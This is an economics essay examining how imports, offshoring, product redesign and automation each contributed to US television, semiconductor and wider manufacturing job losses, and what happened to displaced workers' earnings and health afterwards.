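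But the imports were mostly small black-and-white sets, so counting each one as equal to an American console overstates the work involved. Measured in dollars, imports account for 27 to 37 percent of the fall. The effect on jobs was probably between the unit and dollar ranges, because a large color set took more work than a small black-and-white one but sold for several times as much.

Many of these imports came from American companies. Under item 807.00 of the tariff schedule, a company that assembled American parts abroad paid duty only on the value added there. Television sets imported this way rose from 4 percent of television imports in 1967 to 26 percent, or 1.2 million sets, in 1970. They accounted for more than a third of the growth in television imports over those three years.

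American producers told the Tariff Commission that they could hardly keep a significant share of the market without item 807.00, but the direct saving was small. The average set imported under the rule in 1970 was worth about $47, of which 38 percent was American parts, and the duty was 7 percent, so exempting those parts saved about $1.25 a set. Wages mattered much more. Judging from its output and employment, the Memphis plant at its peak needed about five hours of labor per set, and perhaps four for a black-and-white one. At the end of the 1960s, electronics assemblers earned roughly 50 cents an hour in Mexico and less than 20 cents in Taiwan, so moving four hours of work there from Memphis could save $7 or $8, before shipping. The tariff rule probably influenced where companies bought their parts more than whether they moved.

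### The import limits of 1977

Imports rose from 20 percent of American color television sales in 1975 to 30.5 percent in the first nine months of 1976. All six members of the International Trade Commission found that imports were injuring the industry or threatening to. Three of them acknowledged that new technology had contributed to unemployment, but wrote that such causes "generally pale next to the influence of increased imports". The law required the commission to decide whether imports were an important cause of the industry's troubles and at least as important as any other. Those troubles included low profits and idle factories, so the finding is not an estimate of how many jobs imports eliminated. The commission's staff also blamed the fall in employment on the recession of 1974 and 1975 and the use of more machinery.

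American factories built the same number of color television sets in 1975 as in 1971, but half as many black-and-white ones. Lower output accounts for about 90 percent of the fall in hours worked between those years if all sets count equally, and about half if a color set counts as two black-and-white sets. Some of the lost black-and-white production had moved to American companies' own plants abroad.

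The government then negotiated limits on color television imports from Japan, and later from Taiwan and South Korea. Alic and Harris report that these limits roughly halved imports. By 1981, American factories were producing 10.5 million color sets a year, nearly twice as many as in 1975, but production employment had fallen further. This is the best evidence that competition from finished imports cannot explain the losses after 1976, though it is imperfect because parts kept coming in. Imported circuit boards and picture tubes were worth more than $1 billion in 1980, about a third of the value of domestic output. Japanese companies also avoided the limits by opening assembly plants in the United States, which relied heavily on parts from abroad. Sony imported about 35 percent of its parts from Japan.

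Many American brands changed owners during these years. The number of companies making televisions in the United States fell from 18 in 1968 to 12 in 1976. After General Electric sold RCA's business, Zenith was the only large American-owned company left. A sale did not always lead to job losses. Matsushita bought Motorola's unprofitable Quasar business in 1974, redesigned the sets, automated production and moved some work to Mexico. Alic and Harris think this saved several thousand American jobs, because the plants might otherwise have closed.

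### Did cheap labor delay automation?

For a company with high labor costs, automation and offshoring are often substitutes. Suppose that an insertion line costs $125,000 a year to own and run and does the work of 30 people. If an American worker costs $10,000 a year and a Mexican worker $2,000, the company has these choices:

- hand assembly in the United States: $300,000 a year
- automated assembly in the United States: $125,000 a year
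- hand assembly in Mexico: $60,000 a year, plus shipping and duty

The company will probably move to Mexico. If a law prevented that, it would buy the machines and keep only a few of the 30 American jobs, for people to run and repair the line. Offshoring would therefore directly cause 30 job losses, but its counterfactual effect would be only the few jobs that the law would have saved.

These numbers are invented, but American companies did behave roughly this way. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most of them first responded to Japanese competition by moving labor-intensive work abroad instead of automating it. *The Consumer Electronics Industry and the Future of American Manufacturing* (Sanderson 1989) contrasts them with Hitachi and Matsushita, which developed machines to insert components. In 1970 American workers assembled color televisions slightly more productively than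 Japanese workers. By 1977, according to a consulting firm's estimate that the Office of Technology Assessment cites, Japanese productivity was more than twice as high. Japanese wages were still lower, so high wages alone can't explain why Japan automated first. But Japan was short of workers, and labor shortages ranked first when a 1975 survey asked Japanese electronics companies why they automated. American companies could hire workers in Juárez or Taiwan instead of automating.

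Other differences between the countries could have produced the same result. Sanderson blames American managers for treating television as a mature product and neglecting manufacturing, and she calls offshore assembly a symptom of this failure, not its cause. Borrowing was also cheaper in Japan, which mattered because a line of insertion machines could cost half a million dollars. Cheap labor abroad probably delayed automation in the United States, but nobody has measured by how much. Companies also didn't always choose between automating and moving abroad. Matsushita, for example, put some of Quasar's automated equipment in Mexico.

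### Chips assembled in Asia

Semiconductor companies moved assembly abroad before Japanese competition gave them a reason to. Fairchild Semiconductor began assembling transistors in Hong Kong in the early 1960s, and other companies then set up assembly there and in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. They made the silicon wafers in the United States and flew them to Asia, where workers, again mostly young women, attached hair-thin wires to each chip and sealed it in a case. Alic and Harris report that this could halve production costs, so a company that kept assembly at home risked losing customers to American rivals. By the early 1980s, American companies that sold chips on the open market did about 90 percent of their assembly overseas.

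Automating instead would have been risky. Philco spent heavily on machines to make transistors in the late 1950s, but transistor designs changed so quickly that the equipment became obsolete, and the company later left the business. Hand assemblers could switch to a new design much more easily, and they were easier to dismiss. When chip orders fell in 1974, electronics plants in Mexico fired 20,000 workers in five months, according to *The View from Abroad*.

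American semiconductor employment grew anyway, from 148,300 in 1974 to 273,000 in 1984, but production workers' share fell from 51 to 43 percent. Alic and Harris estimate that American companies employed roughly 150,000 production workers abroad and 115,000 at home. The 150,000 jobs abroad should not all be counted as American losses, because chips assembled at home would have cost more. Companies would have sold fewer of them and had a stronger reason to automate. They might also have employed fewer engineers and wafer workers in the United States.

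By the mid-1980s, people in the industry hoped that better machines would bring assembly back to the United States. Alic and Harris expected this to create jobs mainly for engineers, technicians and supervisors, because the return would depend on automation. In 1992, a committee of the National Academies concluded that offshore plants owed their cost advantage to cheaper materials, not cheaper direct labor. This suggests another obstacle to bringing assembly back, since automation would reduce labor costs but not the price of parts.

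Some television assembly returned when Japanese companies built American plants, but more because of import limits and the rising yen than because of automation. Much of it later moved to Mexico. The National Academies committee found that Toshiba could make a color picture tube more cheaply in the United States than in Japan, but American tube plants still closed in the following years. According to BackStory's *The Boob Tube*, a Zenith plant near Chicago closed in 1998, affecting about 2,000 workers.

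### How much each cause explains

No study reliably estimates how many television jobs were lost to each of redesign, machines, imports and offshoring. An accounting split gives very different results depending on how we measure output.

| Loss | Measure of output | Share that goes with lower output |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, 1971–1975 | All sets counted equally | about 90% |
| Hours, 1971–1975 | A color set counted as two | about 50% |
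| Production jobs, 1971–1981 | Number of sets | none |
| Production jobs, 1971–1981 | Value added | about 50% |

The number of sets rose between 1971 and 1981, so by that measure higher output per worker accounts for the entire job loss. But that measure counts a set with a foreign circuit board and picture tube as if Americans had built all of it. Value added leaves out the cost of purchased parts, and Alic and Harris report that it rose by only about 40 percent per production worker. The number of production workers fell by half, so total value added fell by 30 percent, which accounts for about half of the job loss. That half includes the effect of moving parts production abroad and may include some of the effect of price cutting, which can lower value added even when people do the same work.

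The other half corresponds to higher productivity within the United States, from redesign, machines and better organization. The available figures can't separate these three sources. Manufacturers often redesigned a set so that machines could assemble it, and when engineers removed a component from the design, neither a person nor a machine had to insert it.

Alic and Harris called imports the primary cause because they thought foreign competition had driven companies both to automate and to move abroad. They also made the weaker claim that imports sped up the changes. Transistors made sets more reliable and used less power, and American companies were competing with each other as well as with Japan, so they would probably have redesigned their sets eventually. Without imports, many of the jobs might have lasted some years longer, but most of the work of inserting a thousand components would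 still have disappeared.

### The plant and the industry

Redesign had almost nothing to do with the Memphis closing, because RCA shut the plant before most American color sets used transistors throughout. Imports, RCA's own production in Taiwan and weak demand are much better explanations. But redesign was a major reason the whole industry needed fewer workers by 1981. The industry total also doesn't reflect how RCA chose between its plants, because a job lost in Memphis and gained in Bloomington cancels out.

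Thomson's closure of two American picture-tube factories in 2004 shows the same difference. The company expected its North American tube business to shrink by 40 percent between 2000 and 2006 as customers bought flat panels and other new displays, and it also mentioned Asian imports, according to TV Technology's *Thomson shuts down American picture tube production*. The electrical workers' union reported the loss of 1,375 of its members' jobs and said tube production would move to Mexicali, Mexico (IBEW, 2004). These explanations can both be true, since Thomson needed fewer tube factories as demand fell, and lower costs in Mexico gave it a reason to close the American ones first.

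## The loss of factory jobs after 2000: automation or trade?

Television makers had lost half their production jobs by 1981, but employment in manufacturing as a whole fell much more slowly until 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted a record 19.6 million factory jobs in June 1979, and there were still about 17.3 million in 2000. Manufacturing then lost 5.8 million jobs in ten years, a third of the total, and has since regained only about a fifth of them.

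| Date | Factory jobs |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 19.4 million |
| 1989 | 18.0 million |
| 2000 | 17.3 million |
| 2007 | 13.9 million |
| 2010 | 11.5 million |
| June 2019 | 12.8 million |
| December 2025 | 12.6 million |
| November 2026 | 12.7 million |

The annual averages up to 2010 come from the Economic Policy Institute's table *Total U.S. manufacturing employment, 1970–2013*. By that table's figures, employment fell 31 percent between 2000 and 2012, somewhat more than the 25 percent that Fort and colleagues report. The December 2025 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics series *All Employees, Manufacturing (MANEMP)*, and the latest is from *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a summary of the bureau's data on the financial blog Wolf Street.

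Factories had 104,000 more workers in November 2026 than a year earlier, but the recovery may be weaker than that. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, Chinn (2026) points out that factory employment is almost flat in data from the payroll company ADP, and that the number of production workers has barely risen even in the official data.

Economists argue most about the years from 2000 to 2007, when factories lost 3.4 million jobs before the financial crisis began. Manufacturing had regained all or most of the jobs it lost in earlier recessions, but after the 2001 recession it kept losing jobs while the rest of the economy grew. Factories lost another 2.4 million jobs between 2007 and 2010, when demand collapsed, so any explanation of the whole decade has to account for a deep recession as well as automation and imports.

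### The case for automation

People who blame automation for the job losses usually start with output. In the published statistics, manufacturing's real output (adjusted for inflation) grew 97 percent as fast as the private sector's between 1979 and 2000, and slightly faster between 2000 and 2007. If factories were producing more with far fewer people, machines would seem to have replaced the workers. Farming went through a similar decline, from employing 40 percent of Americans in 1900 to about 1 percent in 2019, and nobody attributes that mainly to imported food.

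The labor economist Stephen Rose makes this argument in *Do Not Blame Trade for the Decline in Manufacturing Jobs*, a 2021 essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Manufacturing's share of American jobs outside farming fell from 32 percent in 1955 to 8 percent in 2019. Half of that decline came while exports and imports were roughly in balance, so a trade deficit can't explain that half. The share also fell from 1973 to 2012 in all 15 industrial countries for which Rose had data. In Germany, which exported more than it imported, it fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 16 in the United States.

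This is good evidence about the long decline in manufacturing's share of jobs, but much weaker evidence about the sudden loss after 2000. Between 1970 and 2000, the number of factory jobs stayed between 16.8 and 19.4 million, and their share fell mainly because employment in the rest of the economy grew. That trend left the number of factory jobs fairly stable for thirty years, so it doesn't explain why a fifth of them disappeared over the next seven years.

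The international comparison also looks different when measured in numbers of jobs. According to a U.S. International Trade Commission analysis that Houseman cites, German manufacturing employment fell by almost 9 percent from 1998 to 2014, far less than in the United States. Japan's fell by about as much as America's, but Japan's working-age population shrank by 9 percent over that period while America's grew by 16 percent.

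Rose also estimated the effect of trade directly. He took the growth in manufactured imports and exports from 1991 to 2019, used tables of what industries buy from one another to trace the effect on each industry's output, and divided that by output per worker. He estimated that imports displaced 8.9 million factory workers and exports required 5.4 million additional workers, for a net loss of 3.5 million jobs. The method probably undercounts jobs lost to cheap imports. If a Chinese chair costs half as much as the American chair it replaces, dividing its price by American output per worker counts only half of the lost work.

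Rose considers 3.5 million jobs lost to trade a small number. He compares it with the 18 million additional factory jobs that would exist if manufacturing had kept its 1960 share of the labor force, which makes trade responsible for about 19 percent of the shortfall. But the number of factory jobs fell by only about 4.3 million between 1991 and 2019, and 3.5 million is 81 percent of that. The first percentage includes jobs that would have been needed to keep up with a growing labor force, while the second includes only the net loss of existing jobs. The second is therefore the relevant one for explaining why factories employed fewer people in 2019 than in 1991. Growing demand at home was adding jobs over the same period while rising productivity was removing them, so the remaining 19 percent of the net loss doesn't measure the effect of automation.

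### Where the 88 percent came from

The best-known estimate in this debate comes from *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), in which Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University attributed about 88 percent of recent factory job losses to productivity growth and only about 13 percent to trade. News reports often described the 88 percent as jobs lost to robots and other automation.

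Hicks and Devaraj applied an accounting split like the one for steel to each manufacturing industry and added a term for trade. They did not count robots or other machines. They also calculated that the factories of 2010 would have needed 20.9 million workers at the productivity levels of 2000, while actual employment by their count was 12.1 million.

The difference of 8.8 million is larger than the whole fall in factory employment over the decade. Stern criticized this kind of calculation in 1933, with his example of replacing London's water pipes with water carriers. If productivity had stayed at its 2000 level, factory goods would have cost more and people would have bought fewer of them, so most of the 8.8 million jobs would never have existed.

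### A better computer counts as more computers

Houseman objects mainly to the output figures. Statistical agencies count improvements in a product as additional output. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for this year's computer than for last year's, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones. She thinks the agencies are right to do this, because a faster computer is worth more to its owner. But the adjustment makes output per worker a very poor measure of automation in this industry.

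Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 10,000 computers a year. Each year's model is 15 percent better than the last, sells for the same price and takes the same amount of work. After ten years the factory still has 100 workers and still makes 10,000 computers a year, but its measured output has roughly quadrupled (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05).

Now suppose the company had also moved half of this production to Asia during those years. The American factory makes 5,000 computers with 50 workers. Its measured output is still twice what it was at the start, and its measured output per worker is four times as high. At the original productivity, this output would have required 202 workers. Hicks and Devaraj's method would therefore count 152 jobs as "not filled due to productivity", although the factory lost only 50 jobs, all of them to Asia.

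Something similar happened in the 2017 edition, which attributes to productivity 3.9 million unfilled jobs in computers and electronics between 2000 and 2010, more than five times the number of jobs that industry lost. Houseman calls this claim "absurd". She writes that computer and chip production had been automated for years, and that the industry's job losses came from offshoring and foreign competition. If the productivity total for all of manufacturing was about the same as in the 2015 edition, the industry contributed more than two-fifths of it, though it produced only around 13 percent of manufacturing's value added.

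The computer industry is small, but its measured output grew so fast that it changed the statistics for all of manufacturing. Between 1977 and 2016, its real output rose by 19,257 percent, compared with 45 percent in the rest of manufacturing and 169 percent in the private sector without computers. Houseman recalculated the main comparisons, excluding the computer industry from both manufacturing and the private sector.

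| Measure | With computers | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing growth as a share of private-sector growth, 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| The same, 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |
| Part of the employment gap that goes with productivity, 1977–2016 | 85% | 39% |
| Part that goes with slower output growth, 1977–2016 | 15% | 61% |

The last two rows apply the accounting split to the gap between employment growth in manufacturing and in the private sector. That gap averaged about 2.5 percentage points a year.

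Excluding computer manufacturing, manufacturing output grew only about 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2016, and in 2016 it was more than 6 percent lower than in 2007. Output in most of manufacturing therefore did not keep rising as employment fell, contrary to the premise of the automation argument.

The same problem affects the data on cars, though less severely, because the agencies also adjust car prices for improvements. Hicks and Devaraj attributed 93 percent of the auto industry's job losses to productivity. Yet the number of vehicles built in the United States fell between 2000 and 2007, while the industry's measured real output grew by about 3.5 percent a year.

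Excluding the computer industry from the data removes the main statistical argument for automation, but it does not prove that trade was responsible. Slow output growth could come from imports, weak exports or customers who wanted other things. Houseman notes that Americans' real consumption of manufactured goods grew faster than their consumption of services after 2000, which counts against weak demand as the explanation. The results also depend on the version of the data. Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth, using older data, found that productivity growth outside computers was practically the same in manufacturing as in the private sector. Houseman found it somewhat higher in manufacturing, which is why productivity still accounts for 39 percent of the gap in her table.

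### How imports raise output per worker

Job losses caused by imports can raise productivity figures, even when those figures are accurate. The surviving furniture plants described earlier are one example. For a simpler one, suppose an industry has two plants with 100 workers each. The modern plant produces $20 million of value a year and the old one $10 million, so the average is $150,000 per worker. If cheap imports then close the old plant, the average rises by a third, to $200,000, although nobody has bought a machine or changed how anyone works.

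An accounting split would attribute only about 59 of the 100 lost jobs to lower output and the other 41 to higher productivity. A newspaper that reported the productivity share as automation would then wrongly attribute 41 jobs lost to imports to robots.

Buying parts abroad also raises output per worker, as when American upholstery companies moved the cutting and sewing of their fabric to China.

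Price statistics can exaggerate this gain. Suppose a factory replaces 1,000 American parts at $10 each with 1,000 Chinese parts at $6. The import price index tracks only monthly changes in the price of the Chinese part, so it never records the drop from $10 to $6. Because the factory spends 40 percent less on parts with no recorded fall in price, it appears in the statistics to be making the same product from 40 percent fewer parts. This raises its measured real value added and therefore its measured productivity. The same flaw understates the growth of imports, so a split that includes a term for trade will tend to understate that term.

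### Did automation speed up after 2000?

If automation caused the sudden fall in employment, it should have sped up around 2000 or begun to affect jobs differently. Houseman found no evidence of either in the research. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors (2014) compared manufacturing industries that invested heavily in information technology with those that invested less. Outside the computer industry, productivity grew somewhat faster in the industries that invested heavily in the 1990s, but the difference faded in the 2000s, when employment fell.

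They also found that when productivity did rise quickly in these industries, output fell and employment fell even faster. That is odd if machines were making the goods cheaper, since lower costs should help a factory sell more. One would expect it if imports were closing the labor-intensive plants and leaving the others open.

Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2015) compared local labor markets instead. Places with many routine jobs, which are easier to automate, had no net fall in employment between 1980 and 2007, though their mix of occupations changed. In manufacturing, automation had its strongest effects in the 1980s and much weaker ones by the 2000s. The robot study does find job losses, but it estimates them at 400,000 nationally from 1993 to 2007, across the whole economy.

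However, some technology spread quickly in these years. Fort and colleagues report that the share of manufacturing firms buying computers jumped in the early 2000s, and that more plants began using electronic networks to coordinate shipments. These findings make it harder to claim that technology was changing no faster than before, though they don't show that machines took over anyone's tasks. Imports from China were also growing rapidly at the same time.

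### Three studies of Chinese imports

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2007, using a method similar to that of the later robot study. They divided the growth in imports from China in each industry among zones according to where that industry's workers were. A zone's exposure was the resulting increase in imports per worker, which was high in zones that made furniture or toys and low in those that made aircraft.

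American imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would increase sales at American factories too. The three economists therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict American imports, much as the robot study used robot adoption in Europe. This method shares the robot study's weakness, since a new technology or a change in taste could have hurt the same industries throughout the rich world.

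An additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people in factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points, relative to other zones. Between 2000 and 2007 Chinese imports rose by about $1,840 per worker, which implies a fall of 1.1 points. Autor, Dorn and Hanson roughly halved this estimate because they could attribute only about half of the growth in imports to changes in China. They estimated that this half led to the loss of about 1.5 million factory jobs from 1990 to 2007, nearly a million of them after 2000.

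They describe these 1.5 million jobs as about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment. As with Rose's estimate, the percentage depends on how the decline is measured. They measured manufacturing employment as a share of the working-age population, which was growing, so the share fell faster than the number of jobs. The number of factory jobs fell by 3.8 million between 1990 and 2007, and 1.5 million is about 40 percent of that.

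Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price (2016) compared 392 manufacturing industries in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, again using Chinese exports to other rich countries to predict American imports. They found that growing competition from China directly eliminated about 560,000 factory jobs between 1999 and 2011, roughly a tenth of the total loss.

A furniture plant that closes also stops buying lumber, varnish and trucking. When the five economists included these effects on suppliers, their estimate of the loss rose to about 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 2 million in the whole economy. Their highest estimate, which also allowed for lower spending in the affected areas, was 2.4 million. The paper's estimates therefore range from 560,000 to 2.4 million, depending on which effects are included.

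In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott studied a change in American trade law. Since 1980, Chinese goods had faced the same low American tariffs as goods from most other countries, but Congress could withdraw the low rates each year. If it had, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from about 4 percent to about 37 percent. In October 2000 the United States made the low rates permanent from the end of 2001. No tariff fell, but a company could now build a factory in China without worrying that its products might suddenly become unaffordable in America.

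Pierce and Schott compared industries that had faced a large threatened tariff increase with those that had faced a small one, before and after the policy change. An industry at the 75th percentile of the threatened increase lost about 8 percent more of its jobs than one at the 25th. They found no similar pattern in the European Union, which had made no such change in its policy toward China. This is evidence against the idea that a new technology cut jobs in the same industries everywhere.

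But Pierce and Schott attribute the job losses to three responses to the policy, not just to imports. Some American companies moved production to China, some Chinese companies expanded their exports, and some American factories bought labor-saving equipment or switched to products that needed less labor. So even this unusually clean estimate of a trade policy's effect includes jobs lost to machines.

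### From local losses to a national total

Like the robot study's comparison of zones, these comparisons of places and industries can't measure the national loss directly. Suppose imports from China close a furniture plant in one town, eliminating 1,000 jobs. A second town of the same size has no furniture plants, but it loses 300 jobs because its sawmills sold lumber to the first. The country has lost 1,300 jobs, but the comparison measures only the difference between the towns' losses, which is 700.

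The comparison can also overstate the loss. If the second town instead gains 300 jobs because cheaper furniture leaves people with more to spend, the comparison gives a loss of 1,300 jobs when the net national loss is 700. Acemoglu and his co-authors corrected part of the undercount by including suppliers, but they still had to assume that gains elsewhere were small.

To get a national figure, economists need a model of the whole economy that includes exports, prices and workers who change jobs. Fort and colleagues cite one that attributes about a quarter of the fall in factory employment between 2000 and 2007 to trade with China. When Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro published their model in 2019, they attributed 550,000 lost jobs to that trade, or about 16 percent of the fall. Such a model can include effects that a comparison misses, but its estimate depends on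 assumptions, such as how easily workers move between industries.

Trade with China was also only part of US trade. An American company that closes a plant in Ohio and serves its European customers from Poland eliminates American jobs without adding to American imports. Houseman cites a study that attributes 13 percent of the fall in factory employment between 1993 and 2011 to multinational companies that began making parts abroad. Houseman also cites Douglas Campbell's estimate that the strong dollar eliminated 1.5 million factory jobs between 1995 and 2008.

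These figures can't be added to the estimates for China. A strong dollar made Chinese goods cheaper in America, and many of the parts made abroad came from China, so the studies count some of the same jobs.

Campbell also found that the jobs did not return when the dollar fell again. By then companies had built foreign plants and trained people to run them, and they had little reason to abandon those plants. This weakens one of Rose's arguments, in which he asks why neither Obama nor Trump could bring the factory jobs back if trade had taken them. Trade may have closed plants that later policies could not reopen.

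No estimate for China alone accounts for most of the job losses after 2000, so Houseman goes further than any of these studies in concluding that trade and globalization were the major factor. She bases this on how much each study leaves out and on how little direct evidence there is for a sudden increase in automation. Her conclusion seems a reasonable reading of the research up to 2018, but it is partly an argument from missing evidence.

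### What plant records can and cannot settle

Fort and colleagues found evidence of effects from both trade and technology in census records of individual plants. They divided manufacturing into 473 narrow industries. Output and employment both fell in 23 percent of these industries between 1977 and 2000, and in 52 percent between 2000 and 2007. An industry that had only automated would be more likely to maintain or increase its output, so the larger share after 2000 fits the growth in imports.

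The geography of job losses changed at the same time. Between 1977 and 2000, the Northeast and the industrial Midwest lost 2.3 million factory jobs while the rest of the country gained 0.8 million, much as tire production had moved from Akron to the South. After 2000 every region lost factory jobs, so companies moving between states can't explain the nationwide loss. The South Atlantic states lost the largest share, 38 percent.

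On the other hand, output rose while employment fell in chemicals and in transportation equipment, which includes cars. This pattern suggests automation, but it can also appear when an industry changes what it makes. "Miscellaneous products" had the same pattern after 2000. Between 1977 and 2000, its biggest job losses had been in dolls and its biggest gains in surgical instruments. A worker who makes surgical instruments produces more dollars of value than one who makes dolls, even without new machines.

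Plant closures give mixed evidence too. In the 2000s, companies were less likely to close their plants that used electronic networks than their other plants. In the same years, companies that faced more competition from China were more likely to go out of business. A plant without a network could close because it was inefficient or because China made its product more cheaply, and often both would be true.

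Fort and colleagues therefore decline to divide the job losses between trade and technology. Nobody has a complete list of the tariffs, trade rules, machines and software that changed over several decades. More importantly, trade and technology affected each other. European companies that faced more Chinese competition adopted more new technology, although in the United States the same competition seems to have reduced innovation. Better communications made overseas supply chains easier to run. American steelmakers' slowness to adopt new furnaces in the 1970s may have helped Japanese mills take their customers, in which case technology contributed to the sales lost to imports.

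For this reason, a confident estimate of the share of job losses due to one cause usually depends on an assumption about the other. Hicks and Devaraj's figure of 88 percent rests on the assumption that output per worker would have risen just as much without imports, so it counts the closing of furniture plants as productivity growth. An import study that includes every response to Chinese competition counts Marlin Steel's new machines as an effect of that competition. If Marlin would have bought them a few years later anyway, the study would be right to count them in 2002 but not in 2010.

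An estimate of the jobs lost to one specific change, such as the growth of Chinese imports after 1999, is easier to defend than an estimate that divides the entire loss among its causes. The estimates for China run from about half a million factory jobs to 1.5 million, depending on the years covered and whether they include suppliers. Subtracting one of these numbers from the total does not give the number of jobs lost to automation, because the remainder also includes jobs lost to the two recessions, the strong dollar and production in other countries. The jobs lost to automation include some lost to machines that factories bought sooner because of imports.

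## What happened to workers after they lost factory jobs

Most long-serving factory workers who lost their jobs found other work, but many never again earned what they would have earned in their old jobs. Economists have followed individual workers through the wage records that employers file for state unemployment insurance, because employment totals for a city such as Youngstown or Akron can't show what happened to each worker's earnings.

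### The Pennsylvania study

The best-known study of this kind is *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). They had quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workers. They picked out 6,435 who had at least six years with one employer by 1980 and left it by 1986, after its workforce had shrunk by 30 percent or more. About three-quarters came from manufacturing. The records don't give reasons for leaving, but few people with that much seniority quit, so most had probably been laid off.

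The comparison group had the same seniority and stayed with one employer through 1986. The table gives average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for the people who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981.

| Year | Lost job in late 1981 | Kept job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 average | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

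The displaced workers earned less even in the 1970s, so the whole gap in 1986 can't be due to job loss. The estimated loss is the growth in the gap:

$8,008 − $2,804 ≈ $5,200 a year.

Simply comparing the same people's earnings before and after the layoff would show a loss of only $2,108, because it leaves out the raises they would have received if they had kept their jobs. Using their pay just before the layoff as the baseline would also understate the loss, because their earnings began to fall about three years before they left, due to temporary layoffs and probably cuts in overtime.

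Jacobson and colleagues found that workers displaced between 1980 and 1986 were, as a group, still earning less in the fifth year after losing their jobs than they would have if they had kept them. The gap was about 25 percent of their 1979 pay and had barely narrowed since the third year. If the losses continued until age 65, they would be worth about $80,000 in the dollars of the time, or more than three years' pay. Unemployment accounts for at most a quarter of that, and the rest comes from lower earnings in later jobs.

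The 25 percent figure leaves out the quarter of displaced workers who never again had wages in Pennsylvania. Counting them as earning nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the estimated loss, but some had moved away or become self-employed. The workers in the comparison group were also fortunate to keep their jobs through a severe recession. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with people who kept jobs at shrinking firms, the loss was a fifth smaller. Workers with this much seniority made up about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally, so the figure doesn't apply to a typical layoff.

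Earnings losses in Pennsylvania also seem to have been worse than average. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek 2010) found that Connecticut workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs earned over 30 percent less at first and up to 15 percent less after six years. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who drew unemployment benefits, and Pennsylvania had an unusually large share of them.

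### Why the losses lasted

A long-serving worker may have skills that are useful mainly to one employer, or may have found a job that suited them unusually well. The old job may also have paid more than other employers would for the same work, because of a union contract or seniority raises.

Union pay probably explains part of the loss in steel. In the fifth year after losing their jobs, workers from primary metals, the industry group that includes steel, were still losing 40 percent of their 1979 earnings, compared with 29 percent for workers from wholesale and retail trade, where unions were weak.

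Whether a factory worker found another factory job mattered more. Those who returned to the same narrow industry lost 17 percent, those who went to a different manufacturing industry lost 19 percent, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. Employers may have hired the strongest candidates back into factories, so some of this gap could reflect differences between the workers.

The Pennsylvania records don't include hours, so they can't show whether people earned less because they worked fewer hours or because they were paid less per hour. Washington State collects data on both hours and earnings. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) compares 2,690 people there who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, after at least six years with one employer, with 13,290 people who kept their jobs through 2014. Everyone in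 both groups had claimed unemployment benefits, so those who kept their jobs had been through at least a temporary layoff.

Five years after losing their jobs, the displaced workers earned 16 percent less than the comparison group, or $8,000 less for someone who would otherwise have earned $50,000. In the first year, almost all of the loss came from working fewer hours, but by the fifth year about 70 percent came from lower hourly pay.

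Seventy percent of these workers moved to firms that paid comparable workers as much as their old employer did, or more. Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the fall in hourly pay to the loss of a good match between worker and employer. For example, a mechanic who knows every fault in one plant's presses is worth more there than at another plant with equally good pay. But their sample covers all industries during the Great Recession, so union pay could still have played a larger role among Pennsylvania steelworkers.

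### Job loss and early death

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched earnings records for Pennsylvania men with high seniority to federal death records from 1980 to 2006. The men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that increase lasted for life, life expectancy would be 1 to 1.5 years shorter for a man who lost his job at forty.

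Only about two or three men in a thousand die each year around age forty, so even doubling that rate adds few deaths. The smaller increase later on lowers life expectancy more, because it continues into ages when many more people die.

Sullivan and von Wachter found that their results were not explained by companies laying off their sickest workers first, which would produce the same pattern even if job loss harmed no one. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009), a Swedish study, addressed this problem by looking at every workplace that closed completely in 1987 and 1988, where the employer couldn't choose whom to keep. Men's risk of death rose 44 percent in the first four years after they lost their jobs. Sweden had universal health care, so losing an employer's health insurance can't fully explain the increase.

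The men in Pennsylvania who lost the most income also tended to have the largest increase in mortality. This suggests the lost earnings caused part of the increase, though heavier drinking or the loss of a daily routine could have contributed too.

### When the old occupation changes

A worker who loses a job for reasons unrelated to technology can still be hurt by technological change when looking for the next one. For example, a drafter who works on paper might lose her job because her company goes bankrupt in a recession. If every new drafting job requires design software, she has to learn it or take lower-paid work that uses the skills she already has.

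Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job advertisements to measure how much computer and software requirements had grown in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. Displaced workers lost considerably more earnings if they came from occupations where these requirements had grown a lot than if they came from occupations that had changed little. Braxton and Taska trace the difference to workers who switched occupations.

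The 45 percent is a share of lost earnings, so it doesn't mean that technology caused 45 percent of the layoffs. It could also include the effects of other changes, if occupations with fast-growing software requirements were changing in ways that job advertisements don't capture.

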